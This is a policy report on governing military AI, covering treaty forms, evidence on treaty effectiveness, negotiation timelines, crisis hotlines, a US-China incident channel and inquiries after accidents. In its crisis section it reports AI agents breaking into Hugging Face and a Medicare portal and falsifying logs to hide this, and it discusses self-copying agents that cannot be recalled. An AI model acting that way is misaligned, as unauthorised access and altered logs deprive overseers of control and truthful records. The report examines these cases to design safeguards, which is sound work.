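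Abbott and colleagues do not assume that more law is better. Softer commitments are usually easier to reach and revise, and they leave governments freer to act. They can also become stricter over time. In 1985 states agreed on a binding but general convention to protect the ozone layer, and two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which set precise limits.

Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, distinguishes an agreement's legal form from its depth and its review. Depth is how far the agreement makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway, and review is how others monitor and respond to the state's conduct. He argues that there are trade-offs among the three. A government about to accept a legal duty worries more about being caught in breach, so it bargains for an easier duty or weaker checks. The same government might promise more in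 a non-binding text.

The 2002 Moscow Treaty between the United States and Russia, for example, was legally binding, but it mostly recorded cuts to nuclear forces that George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin had already announced. It set up no inspections of its own, and its limit took effect on the day the treaty was due to expire.

Applied to one example of each form, the five features look like this:

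| Form and example | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Depth | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-building measure: Vienna Document | Low, a political commitment | High, with thresholds in days, troops and tanks | Low | Shallow: states inform, but keep their forces | Questions, observers and inspections |
| Risk-reduction measure: Directive 3000.09 | None towards other states | Low on human judgement, higher on who must approve a weapon | None | Moderate | Pentagon officials |
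| Arrangement: US political declaration on military AI | Low | Low | Low | Shallow | Meetings of endorsers |
| Treaty: INF Treaty | High | High | Low | Deep: both sides destroyed a class of missiles | Inspections by the other side |

The INF Treaty was binding, demanding and closely inspected, a combination that Raustiala's trade-off makes unlikely but does not rule out. The United States and the Soviet Union managed this partly because they were the only two parties, and each could see for itself whether the other was destroying its missiles. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have dozens of parties and much less for inspectors to observe, so the pressure to keep its requirements weak would be stronger.

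An arrangement can be more precise than the American declaration. The Wassenaar lists, for example, are precise but create no legal duty between members.

### Does a legal duty change what states do?

Scharre and Lamberth found that a binding form made almost no difference to whether past limits on weapons held. Statistical research on treaties in general is hardly more encouraging. The broadest survey is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). Hoffman says in an article for Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. Only about 82 of these, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, according to Nautilus' *Do international treaties work*.

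The team looked at treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters, security, and trade and finance. Only those on trade and finance were associated with measurable progress towards their aims. The team also compared four design features that negotiators can choose: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion, showed any potential to make treaties outside trade and finance work better. Signing seems to have mattered more than the later legal steps, since ratification had much smaller effects and entry into force had none.

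These findings should lower confidence that a binding text will change conduct just because it is binding, but they are a much poorer guide to arms control. Studies of this kind usually compare many countries over many years, and a treaty between the only two states that matter leaves no relevant non-parties to compare them with. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, apparently the plan for the same review, listed environment, finance, health, human rights, humanitarianism and trade as fields to compare, but not arms control.

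Comparing members with non-members can also hide a treaty's success. If the mine ban helped persuade the United States, which never joined, to limit its own use of mines, the comparison would understate the ban's effect. Treaties meant to prevent very rare events are also hard to evaluate, because decades without a nuclear war could be due to the treaties or to luck.

Nor did Hoffman and colleagues test voluntary agreements against treaties. A government can't cite their survey as evidence that a declaration would do better.

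The finding on enforcement is plausible but hard to apply to military AI. Members of a trade agreement can punish a member that cheats by closing their markets to it, but expelling a state from a weapons treaty frees it to build the weapon. Members of a military AI regime would have to withhold something else the state wants, such as chips, components or places in joint exercises. That might work against a middle-sized power that buys its equipment abroad, but few countries could do it to the United States or China.

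What counts as success also matters. *How compliance understates effectiveness* distinguishes obeying a rule from changing behaviour because of it. States often comply with shallow commitments because they would have acted that way anyway. A rule can also change behaviour without being fully obeyed. In an invented example, an army accepts a rule that officers must spend two minutes checking each target, and the average check rises from 20 seconds to 90. The army is breaking the rule, but the rule has changed its conduct far more than a promise of "appropriate" care would have.

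### How long agreements take

Even a treaty that would work protects nobody while governments are still negotiating it. Agreements have taken effect anywhere from days to more than a decade after the first serious proposal.

| Agreement | Form | First proposed | Took effect | Time | Leading military powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Confidence-building measure in a binding text | 1968 | 1972 | 4 years | United States and Soviet Union |
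| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | Risk-reduction measure | September 1991 | October 1991 | 8 days | United States and Soviet Union |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Arrangement | 1993 | 1996 | Nearly 3 years | United States and Russia, but not China |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Treaty | 1958 | 1970 | Over 11 years | United States and Soviet Union at once, China in 1992 |
| Blinding laser protocol | Treaty | 1986 | 1998 | Nearly 12 years | China in 1998, Russia in 1999, United States in 2009 |
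| Anti-personnel mine ban | Treaty | 1992 | 1999 | Over 6 years | None of the three |

The quickest case, an unusual one, began in September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, when President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps. The two leaders signed nothing and arranged no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not finished its part. Carrying out the pledges took years, but the decisions took little more than a week because each leader was limiting his own forces and feared what might happen to the Soviet weapons.

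These figures depend on the starting date. The mine ban took less than two and a half years if counted from Canada's October 1996 invitation to a separate conference. A treaty can be even quicker when its content is already settled. In the case of the Moscow Treaty, Bush announced his cuts in November 2001, and the treaty was in force by June 2003.

The table also includes only completed agreements, so an average taken from it makes treaties look faster than they are. In 1954, India's prime minister called for an end to nuclear tests. The General Assembly adopted a comprehensive ban in 1996, and the ban is still not in force.

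The parties to the CCW have set 2028 as the deadline for their talks on autonomous weapons. A CCW protocol enters into force six months after the twentieth state accepts it, and the laser protocol took nearly three years from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, a protocol agreed in late 2028 would take effect around the middle of 2031, with roughly five years of the coming decade left. If the Geneva talks failed and some governments then repeated Canada's approach, they might finish at about the same time, but probably without the leading powers. If a treaty on the most capable models took as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would not take effect until 2038.

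Getting the United States to join a treaty would be a further hurdle. The Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, a process that Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022) describe in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* as slowly dying. They find that non-binding agreements increasingly overshadow both treaties and the binding agreements that presidents make without the Senate. Washington is therefore more likely to accept an agreement with less legal force, whatever its allies want.

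Confidence-building measures and national limits could be in place for most of the decade, so before 2031 they are the main alternatives to having no new rules. But a limit that a president adopts in 2027 would have to survive the 2028 and 2032 elections to last until 2036. A treaty that takes years to complete therefore has some value even if it adds little to existing policy, because leaving it usually requires public notice and a waiting period.

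### One regime or several?

Governments that need several forms could still try to combine them in a single convention. It might have chapters on weapons, nuclear command, exports and advanced models, with shared definitions and one secretariat. Negotiators would have to decide where each system belonged, so they would notice if decision-support software had no chapter. They could also exchange concessions across subjects. For example, China might accept rules on exporting drones in return for limits on uncrewed surveillance near its coast. A small defence ministry with one expert could attend one set of meetings instead of five.

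Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, explain why comprehensive regimes are rare. They expect one only when nearly all the most powerful actors have similar enough interests across a broad subject. Otherwise states tend to produce a regime complex, a set of narrower regimes with some links but no overall design. Climate policy in 2010 was an example, with a near-universal UN convention, the Kyoto Protocol, small clubs of large emitters, bilateral deals and funds run by the World Bank.

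Military AI fails their test for a comprehensive regime, because the United States, Russia and China do not even agree on which talks to support. A regime complex has begun to form from the CCW, the summits on responsible military AI, the supplier groups, the informal exchanges in Geneva and the contacts between Washington and Beijing.

Keohane and Victor also see advantages in this, because narrow regimes can change more easily when knowledge is uncertain, and one built for a different purpose may prove useful. They cite studies that found the Montreal Protocol, written to protect the ozone layer, had done much more to limit warming gases than the Kyoto Protocol. An ordinary rule on how close ships may come to each other could likewise prevent more accidents involving AI than a declaration on AI. Still, in slides for a lecture with the same title, Keohane (2010) called regime complexes "not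 ideal" and said an optimal comprehensive regime would be better.

The comparison with climate is limited because one group's emissions cuts help everybody, so partial efforts add up, whereas if one group of states gives up a weapon, a rival outside the group may gain an advantage. The members may then abandon their restraint. Overlapping regimes therefore suit limits that protect the state adopting them, such as requiring two independent sensors for nuclear warning. They are much less suited to limits on useful weapons, unless the main rivals belong to the same group.

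A club that depends on its founder is only as reliable as the founder's interest in it. This should worry supporters of the American declaration, because one of the climate clubs also failed this way. The Bush administration created the Asia-Pacific Partnership for countries without strict targets under Kyoto, and offered them cooperation on clean technology. The other countries did not find the offer very credible, because parts of the administration remained hostile to any climate policy.

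The most obvious drawback of a regime complex is that it leaves gaps. Each forum has its own subject and members, and nobody is responsible for the risks that none of them covers. Climate negotiators at least shared a scientific panel that assessed the evidence. The scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025 covers only non-military uses, so military AI has no equivalent body to tell the forums which risks they are all missing.

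States can also choose the forum that suits them by moving an issue to another body, abandoning a body, or pursuing the same aim in several at once. Opponents of a rule can delay it by insisting in each forum that the discussion belongs elsewhere. But supporters of the mine ban also changed forums, and would not have got their treaty if they had stayed in the CCW. A government that can block a text in only one forum has less power than it would in a single comprehensive regime run by consensus.

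A more serious objection is that weak agreements displace strong ones. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, argue that binding and voluntary rules can undermine as well as complement each other. A government that dislikes a treaty can sign a declaration, tell its public that it has acted, and argue that the declaration needs time to work.

The best historical example is a partial treaty, not a voluntary text. The 1963 test ban stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons in the open air, which had spread fallout and frightened the public. Both then held hundreds of underground tests, and the comprehensive ban took another 33 years to agree. The partial ban may have removed the pressure for a full one. But the two sides had already failed to agree on inspections, so the realistic alternative in 1963 could have been no ban at all.

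In other cases, weak or general agreements helped bring about stricter ones instead of replacing them. The CCW's weak landmine rules helped to provoke the full ban, and the general ozone convention led to a strict protocol. So far, the declarations on military AI don't seem to have weakened support for a treaty on autonomous weapons either. Austria, for example, worked on the American declaration and still proposed treaty negotiations in Geneva. The General Assembly's majorities on autonomous weapons have also stayed large.

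That evidence is weakest for the countries that matter most, because governments such as Austria's were never looking for an excuse to avoid binding rules. The United States opposed such rules before it wrote its declaration, so it is hard to blame the declaration for its current position. Displacement is more likely where people who wanted a strong text are satisfied with a weak one. Campaigners against autonomous weapons are well organised and plainly not satisfied. There is no comparable campaign on decision-support software, so a vague promise of human involvement could more easily end the discussion there.

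## What would a regime do in the first hours after a catastrophe?

Every kind of rule will sometimes fail, and a government whose ship is burning has to act long before anyone can establish who broke which rule. Sisson's preparedness regimes deal with this situation. The governments involved would, in roughly this order, detect what has happened, notify the other side, stop or isolate the system, convey that nobody intended the act, hold back retaliation, and protect civilians.

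An attack by software is much harder to detect than a missile hitting a ship. In July 2026, agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents took part during what was supposed to be a safety exercise, and they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

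A government that knows what happened may still keep quiet. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that came down in Pakistan. The two armies had a hotline, but India acknowledged the launch only two days later, after a Pakistani general had described the missile's flight at a press conference. Pakistan did not retaliate. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, which made it easier for Pakistan to wait.

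The owner then has to stop the system that failed and every other copy of it, since copies of the same software probably share the fault. An air force loses little by grounding a type of aircraft after a crash in peacetime, but a navy that switches off its uncrewed vessels in a crisis gives up part of its defence when it most fears an attack. Meanwhile the victim's leaders have to restrain their forces long enough to hear an explanation.

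Forces on alert after a catastrophe may attack civilians by mistake. On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence crew expecting a counter-attack shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had not closed its airspace. Governments should therefore clear airliners and merchant ships from the area in the first hour, without waiting to finish the other tasks.

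### Instruments that already exist

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a long letter from Nikita Khrushchev took about half a day to reach President Kennedy in English. The following June, their governments agreed to set up a direct link, the original "hotline". It used teleprinters rather than telephones because a written message is harder to misunderstand and gives the recipient time to think.

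| Instrument | Trigger | Who must act | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow-Washington hotline, 1963 | An emergency, as either government judges it | Each government, which delivers incoming messages to its own leader | Promptly |
| US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971 | An unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, or unidentified objects on missile warning systems, if either could lead to war | The government that learns of it; the weapon's owner must also try to make it harmless | Immediately |
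| Nuclear risk reduction centres, 1987 | Events listed in other agreements, such as missile launches | Duty staff in each capital | As each agreement requires, for example 24 hours before a launch |
| Convention on early notification, 1986 | A nuclear accident whose radiation may cross a border and endanger people there | The state responsible for the facility | "Forthwith" |
| Convention on assistance, 1986 | A request from a state that needs help | States that receive the request | Promptly decide whether they can help |

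The hotline worked well in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards the ship. President Johnson told the Soviet premier over the hotline that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Soviet ships in the area might otherwise have concluded that the United States was joining the war.

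The 1971 US-Soviet agreement is the closest precedent for military AI because it requires a country both to notify the other side and to stop the weapon. The weapon's owner must make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it before it does damage. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side must act in a way that reduces the chance of the other misinterpreting its actions. But the agreement covers only nuclear incidents, so it would not apply to a drone armed with conventional missiles, no matter how many people the drone killed.

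Risk reduction centres mostly handle routine messages. Washington and Moscow opened theirs in 1988 and staffed them around the clock, so that each side had people who knew the equipment and the forms. In 2013 the two governments extended the link between the centres to cyber incidents, and the Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. The governments did not have to create a new channel for a new kind of incident, which is a good reason to add AI to existing centres.

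The two 1986 conventions, which followed the Chernobyl disaster, work through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The first requires a state to report a nuclear accident's nature, time and exact location to the agency and to states that the radiation may reach, then keep supplying information that helps them limit the harm. Each party must name a contact point that is always available. The duty to report does not cover nuclear weapons accidents, though the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty said they would report those voluntarily. The second convention lets a state ask for experts or equipment and specify what it needs, but no other state has to agree.

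A state can ignore the duty to notify. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, most likely from the southern Urals. No government reported an accident, and Russia denied being the source. Neighbouring countries at least knew from the readings that something had happened. A fault in a rival's targeting software emits nothing that other countries can measure, so notification would depend even more on the rival's honesty.

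### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have no equivalent of the 1971 agreement. When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they added a channel for incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and promised another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council announced a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and promised another exchange "in November 2026". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also claimed both sides had agreed to call the technology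 "super intelligence", but Beijing's text kept "AI". Neither text defines an incident, which matters much more than this harmless disagreement over the name.

On 10 November, Scott Bessent said the channel would let the two sides alert each other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command. VOA noted that he did not say whether the channel was working. Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc* reports that, as of early December, neither government had announced that it was.

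The dialogue may already have met, depending on whether talks during September's trade consultations count. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that teams from the two countries discussed AI there. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), from Taiwan's United Daily News, treats those talks as the first session, chaired by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, and gives 27 November as the date of the next. Neither government seems to have published an account of a session on that day.

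Outside experts disagree about what should trigger the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold might produce so many alerts that officials stopped reading them carefully, while Chan's might produce one only after people had died. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would also count.

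The two governments could set two thresholds for alerts. Technical staff would exchange notices of unauthorised access, and political leaders would hear only about serious harm or a threat to critical systems. Sisson told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. But the public statements don't indicate who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

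It is also unclear whether the channel covers weapons. Sisson divides the likely incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI, and a malfunctioning naval drone would fit neither category. Bessent and He are economic officials with no military command. The armed forces have their own contacts, including a working group on crisis communication that met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). If a military system failed, each government would first have to decide which of its channels to use, and the two might choose differently.

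### When a company knows first

A government can pass on only what it knows, and a private company may learn of an incident before any government does. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported this to the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks later.

Part of that delay may have come before OpenAI noticed the intrusion and part afterwards, but the effect on the Australian government was the same. Even if Australia and the United States had promised to notify each other of AI incidents within an hour, neither could have reported an incident it did not know about. If the agent had entered a Chinese health portal, Chinese officials might have found the intrusion first, traced it to American servers and asked the US government for an explanation. American officials could then have denied it in good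 faith and, in September, appeared to have lied.

Triolo therefore thinks that both governments first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. A possible model is the European Union's cyber security rules, which require operators of important services to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, even if they are still investigating it. A law for AI companies should also count the deadline from when a company first suspects an incident, and should state that an early report is not an admission of liability. Otherwise a company's lawyers will have good reason to delay the report by continuing to investigate.

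However, a deadline does not ensure that a company will detect an incident. The Hugging Face agents falsified logs, so a company would also need records that its agents cannot alter.

### An uncrewed vessel kills 200 people

A hypothetical case shows what difference the four forms would make. State A has 12 uncrewed vessels with anti-ship missiles in waters that state B also claims. An update has given all 12 the same fault. At 2 a.m., one of them misidentifies a transport ship of B's navy as a warship about to fire and launches two missiles. The transport sinks, killing 200 of the 260 people aboard.

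Without a regime, the first hour goes badly. B's radar shows where the missiles came from, but not whether anyone ordered the launch. A's operators see a report that their vessel has engaged a target, but don't know whether a senior officer approved it. B orders its captains to fire on any of A's uncrewed vessels that come within 20 kilometres. When A detects B's radars switching on, it puts its own fleet on alert. Sixty survivors are in the water, but B's rescue helicopters hold back because another of A's vessels is nearby.

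By the sixth hour, B's foreign minister has called twice, but nobody in A wants to speak to him until the leadership has met. A's navy has told reporters that the transport was in A's waters. That is true according to A's maps, but to B it sounds like a justification. In the twelfth hour, B sinks two of the uncrewed vessels. A third vessel returns fire and kills 30 more people.

A's engineers find the fault after 24 hours, and A announces a malfunction. This is the second explanation B has heard, and it has lost 230 people. By the end of the third day, B has bombed the station that controls the vessels, and A's leaders are choosing targets for their own strikes.

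Events need not go this way. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit an American frigate, the USS Stark, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Iraq called it a mistake, and the United States accepted this and did not retaliate. But the United States was leaning towards Iraq in Iraq's war with Iran, which gave it a reason to believe the Iraqis that A and B, as rivals, do not have.

**Confidence-building measures.** The two naval headquarters have a tested line and a standard form for reporting failures. After 20 minutes, A's duty officer tells B which vessel fired and where the other 11 are, and says that headquarters gave no order to fire. B can't check the claim about orders, but it can check the positions by radar and route its helicopters around the other vessels, which are still armed and faulty. B's cabinet has A's explanation at its first meeting instead of a day later.

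**Risk-reduction measures.** Suppose A requires a person to approve every launch except in self-defence, since a rule without that exception might well have prevented the attack. A also has a shut-off and a standing order to use it on every vessel of the same type if one fires unexpectedly. Nine of the 11 stop within 15 minutes. Two are out of radio contact and keep moving until a timer ends their mission at the sixth hour. B sees nine vessels stop, which is some evidence that A did not plan a battle. But without a line to A's headquarters, B may think the other two are carrying out an attack, so A needs some way to explain why they are still moving.

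**Arrangements.** An arrangement changes little in the first hours, because a group of states that meets once or twice a year has no staff on duty around the clock. By the end of the first day, other members that bought the same software can switch off their own vessels. Members friendly with both sides can press A to talk and B to wait. If A has kept test records in the group's format, outside engineers can begin to read them by the third day. The arrangement could help sooner if its members set up an emergency contact list, which would take almost no effort.

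**Treaties.** A protocol like the one under discussion in Geneva would give B grounds for a legal complaint if A had ignored limits on targets or area, but it would not give either side more time. A treaty that extended the 1971 agreement to conventional autonomous weapons would help more, because A's duty officer would be legally required to report the launch and could do so without first asking a minister. If the treaty set a one-hour deadline, A would be in breach if it had not reported by then. B would still have to decide whether A was silent out of confusion or hostility.

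B's right to retaliate would be limited in any case. The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence, and customary law requires that force to be necessary and proportionate. If A has stopped its vessels and is helping to rescue survivors, B would find it hard to show that bombing a port was necessary. This legal argument would have some influence on B's cabinet, but probably less than pictures of the sinking ship.

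### Calls that nobody answers

A hotline helps only if someone answers it. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. For about 12 hours, the American ambassador could not get senior Chinese officials to talk to him, even though he was a retired admiral who knew many Chinese officers. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

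The American and Chinese defence ministries agreed to set up a telephone link in 2008 and added procedures for crises in 2015. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. His counterpart refused, which better equipment would not have prevented.

There are at least two explanations for such refusals. Officials may be unable to speak until the leadership has settled on a line, or Beijing may use silence to show displeasure. The second seems to explain why the maritime safety talks stopped in 2022. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* links the break to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as speaker of the US House of Representatives.

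The remedies differ too. Leaders can authorise duty officers in advance to send and acknowledge a few standard messages, so the officers would not have to wait for instructions. Using a channel regularly also helps. American and Soviet operators tested their hotline every hour, often with passages from literature. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking, and Godek and Elmgren want communications channels set up before a crisis.

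None of this would stop a leader who wanted to cut contact. The two governments could agree never to suspend the emergency line, whatever happened to other talks, but either could break the promise. Written messages would limit the damage, because the recipient can read a failure report even if it refuses to reply. Unlike the Americans in 2001 and 2023, who needed a conversation, a state whose own weapon has malfunctioned mostly needs the other side to receive its message.

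### False excuses and forged messages

A state that attacked deliberately could also claim a malfunction, and B knows this. Suppose B initially thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. Suppose also that a state that had an accident would always report it, and that an attacker would falsely claim one 80 per cent of the time. A's claim then raises B's estimate of the probability of an accident only from 50 to about 56 per cent.

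B can learn much more from A's actions. Suppose a state that had an accident would switch off its other vessels 80 per cent of the time, while an attacker would do so only 5 per cent of the time because it needs them for the next strike. If B hears the claim and also sees the vessels stop, the probability of an accident rises to about 95 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why A should spend the first hour taking steps that would put an attacker at a disadvantage. A could also move its crewed ships back and let B's rescuers through.

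This evidence is weaker if A wanted only to sink one ship, because A would then lose little by switching off the rest of its vessels and waiting for B to calm down. B would have to consider whether A had anything to gain from the sinking and check records from before the launch. Christopher LaRoche raised the same problem for cyber operations in an article quoted by The Straits Times. He wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

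A third state that wanted a war could also forge a threat from A, and an attacker in A's armed forces could forge reassurance. Convincing imitations of a leader's voice are now cheap to make. The usual remedy is to exchange cryptographic keys in peacetime and confirm an urgent message by a second route, such as an embassy. The Institute for Security and Technology, the American think tank that published the article by Kelly and colleagues, is also working on CATALINK, a communications system meant to keep working when a crisis knocks out ordinary networks. Even when a secure system proves who sent a message, the recipient still has to judge whether the sender is telling the truth.

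### Agents that nobody can recall

A cyber agent that copies itself would be harder to locate than the uncrewed vessels, because it may be running on thousands of computers in countries outside the dispute. NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military intelligence released against Ukraine in June 2017, spread around the world within hours and also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. Its makers could not recall it, and it was far simpler than an agent that can look for new ways into a network.

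A's options would depend on where the agent runs. If the agent relies on a model on a company's servers, the company can cut it off within minutes of finding out. If it has copied a model onto other people's machines, A has to ask their owners for help, and could tell them which files to look for, which addresses to block and which weaknesses the agent exploits.

That notice would reveal how A's cyber weapon works, and B could use the same weaknesses against others. Triolo told VOA that an incident channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A could limit what it reveals by first sending only what B needs to block the agent and keeping the rest for engineers to discuss later.

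Designers could make some of this easier by giving an agent the same kind of expiring code as the lock suggested for stolen munitions, though a capable agent might remove it. A military that releases agents into foreign networks should therefore write the warning notice and decide who may send it before releasing them.

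## Who would investigate, assist the victims and pay?

A warning notice lets other governments block a runaway cyber agent, but they still won't know why it escaped or who should pay for the damage. Answering those questions can take years and depends on evidence that somebody has to save in the first few days.

### What investigators would need

If an uncrewed vessel sank a transport ship and killed 200 people, investigators would have to consider malfunction, misuse, third-party interference and intent, and more than one of these could apply.

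To test for a malfunction, engineers run the same version of the software, with the same settings, on the vessel's recorded sensor data and see whether it again gives the command to fire. They have to do this many times because some AI models give different outputs for the same input.

Investigators can find evidence of misuse in orders, training records and operators' actions. Someone may have sent the vessel into waters unlike those in its tests, or switched off a safeguard. An outsider may have altered the software or fed false signals to the sensors. To check for this, engineers can compare the vessel's software with the approved copy, and its radar data with what other ships recorded at the same time.

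A deliberate attack is the hardest explanation to rule out. An autonomous vessel that sinks a transport ship on secret orders has worked correctly, and its log may record only that it classified the ship as a hostile warship. Investigators would need the messages between commanders, which a guilty government would not hand over.

An event log puts all these traces in order. If a navy seals its logs for routine checks, investigators can also tell whether anyone has rewritten them. But an entry recording that an officer pressed "approve" doesn't show what the officer understood, so the log should also preserve what was on the screen. The navy may overwrite the last copies of the faulty software if it sends a corrected version to its other 11 vessels that night, so it should first set one vessel's computers aside untouched.

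No single party holds all the evidence. The navy has the orders and the sensor data, the victim may have the wreckage and its own radar recordings, and the supplier often has the training data, test results and history of updates. *Responsible by Design* (2025), from GC REAIM, an international commission that the Dutch government launched, recommends that armed forces record design decisions, changes, tests and uses throughout a system's life, partly to provide evidence for legal assessment.

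Most states will buy military AI rather than build it. *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (Argüello, 2026) advises them to check before signing a contract whether the supplier can update the system remotely, whether they may audit it, and what obligations the supplier has to its home government. That government could forbid the supplier to cooperate with an inquiry, even if the contract promised cooperation. A careful buyer would therefore insist on holding its own copy of each version of the system, along with the test results.

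### Who can start an inquiry, and who can stop it

Existing inquiries into air crashes and chemical attacks differ in who controls them and in whether they assign blame.

| Inquiry | Who can start it | Who can block it | Does it assign blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation inquiry | Normally the state where the aircraft crashed | That state, by running it slowly or badly | No |
| UN Secretary-General's mechanism | The Secretary-General, after a report from any member state | A state that refuses entry to its territory | No |
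| Joint mechanism on Syria, 2015–2017 | The Security Council | Any permanent member | Yes |
| Chemical weapons attribution team, since 2018 | The head of the chemical weapons organisation, for attacks in Syria | No single state, though Syria could refuse entry | Yes |

Under civil aviation rules, the only purpose of an accident inquiry is to prevent future accidents. Pilots and engineers are more likely to admit mistakes if investigators aren't looking for someone to punish. The states that designed and built the aircraft can take part and bring the manufacturer's experts. A similar rule for military AI would be useful when only the supplier understands a model. However, the civil aviation rules do not cover military aircraft, and they rely heavily on the state leading the inquiry. After Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, Iran led the inquiry and blamed a missile crew that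 had failed to realign its equipment after moving it. Canada and Ukraine rejected Iran's report as inadequate because it barely explained why Iran had left its airspace open.

The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons without asking the Security Council. In August 2013, a team already in Damascus for such an investigation examined the attack on the suburb of Ghouta and reported within four weeks that rockets had delivered sarin, a nerve agent. Its mandate did not allow it to say who had fired them.

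The Security Council then set up a joint mechanism with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to identify those responsible. The mechanism blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and Islamic State for others. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed its renewal in the autumn of 2017. The following June the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to have the organisation itself identify those responsible. Russia could not veto this decision, because the OPCW's members can decide by a two-thirds majority. The OPCW's new team has since named the Syrian air force in several cases.

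An equivalent body for military AI could have to rely on the attacker for evidence, a problem that chemical inspectors mostly avoid. Sarin leaves residues in soil and blood, which a neutral laboratory can test without the attacker's help. A drone's wreckage may show who owned it, but if its memory has burned, the data explaining what it did may exist only on the owner's servers.

Assigning blame and preventing a recurrence also need separate teams. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, the Dutch Safety Board determined what kind of missile it was, while criminal investigators looked for the people who had supplied and fired it. Russia vetoed an international tribunal, but a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence. If one team had done both jobs, witnesses would have had good reason to tell it less.

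### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas on a scheduled flight to Dubai. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at it and killed all 290 people aboard.

The Vincennes had the Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar and helps a crew identify and attack them. That day the Pentagon said the aircraft had been outside the commercial air corridor and descending towards the ship at high speed. The system's recordings showed that the aircraft was inside the corridor, climbing, and sending a civilian identification code.

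The Navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. One operator had reported a military code, probably because his equipment was still picking up signals from the airfield, which military aircraft also used. Others told the captain that the aircraft was descending, a mistake Fogarty attributed to stress and "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously fit the data to that expectation.

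But the ship's displays made the human error easier to make. The large displays did not show altitude, so operators had to read it as a number on a small screen and work out, during a battle, whether it was rising or falling. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended better displays. An inquiry limited to whether the person or the software had failed would have missed this problem. It could easily recur in a system whose model is right but whose screen is confusing.

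The International Civil Aviation Organization held its own inquiry and found that most of the American warnings had gone out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. The ships could not listen to civilian air traffic control either.

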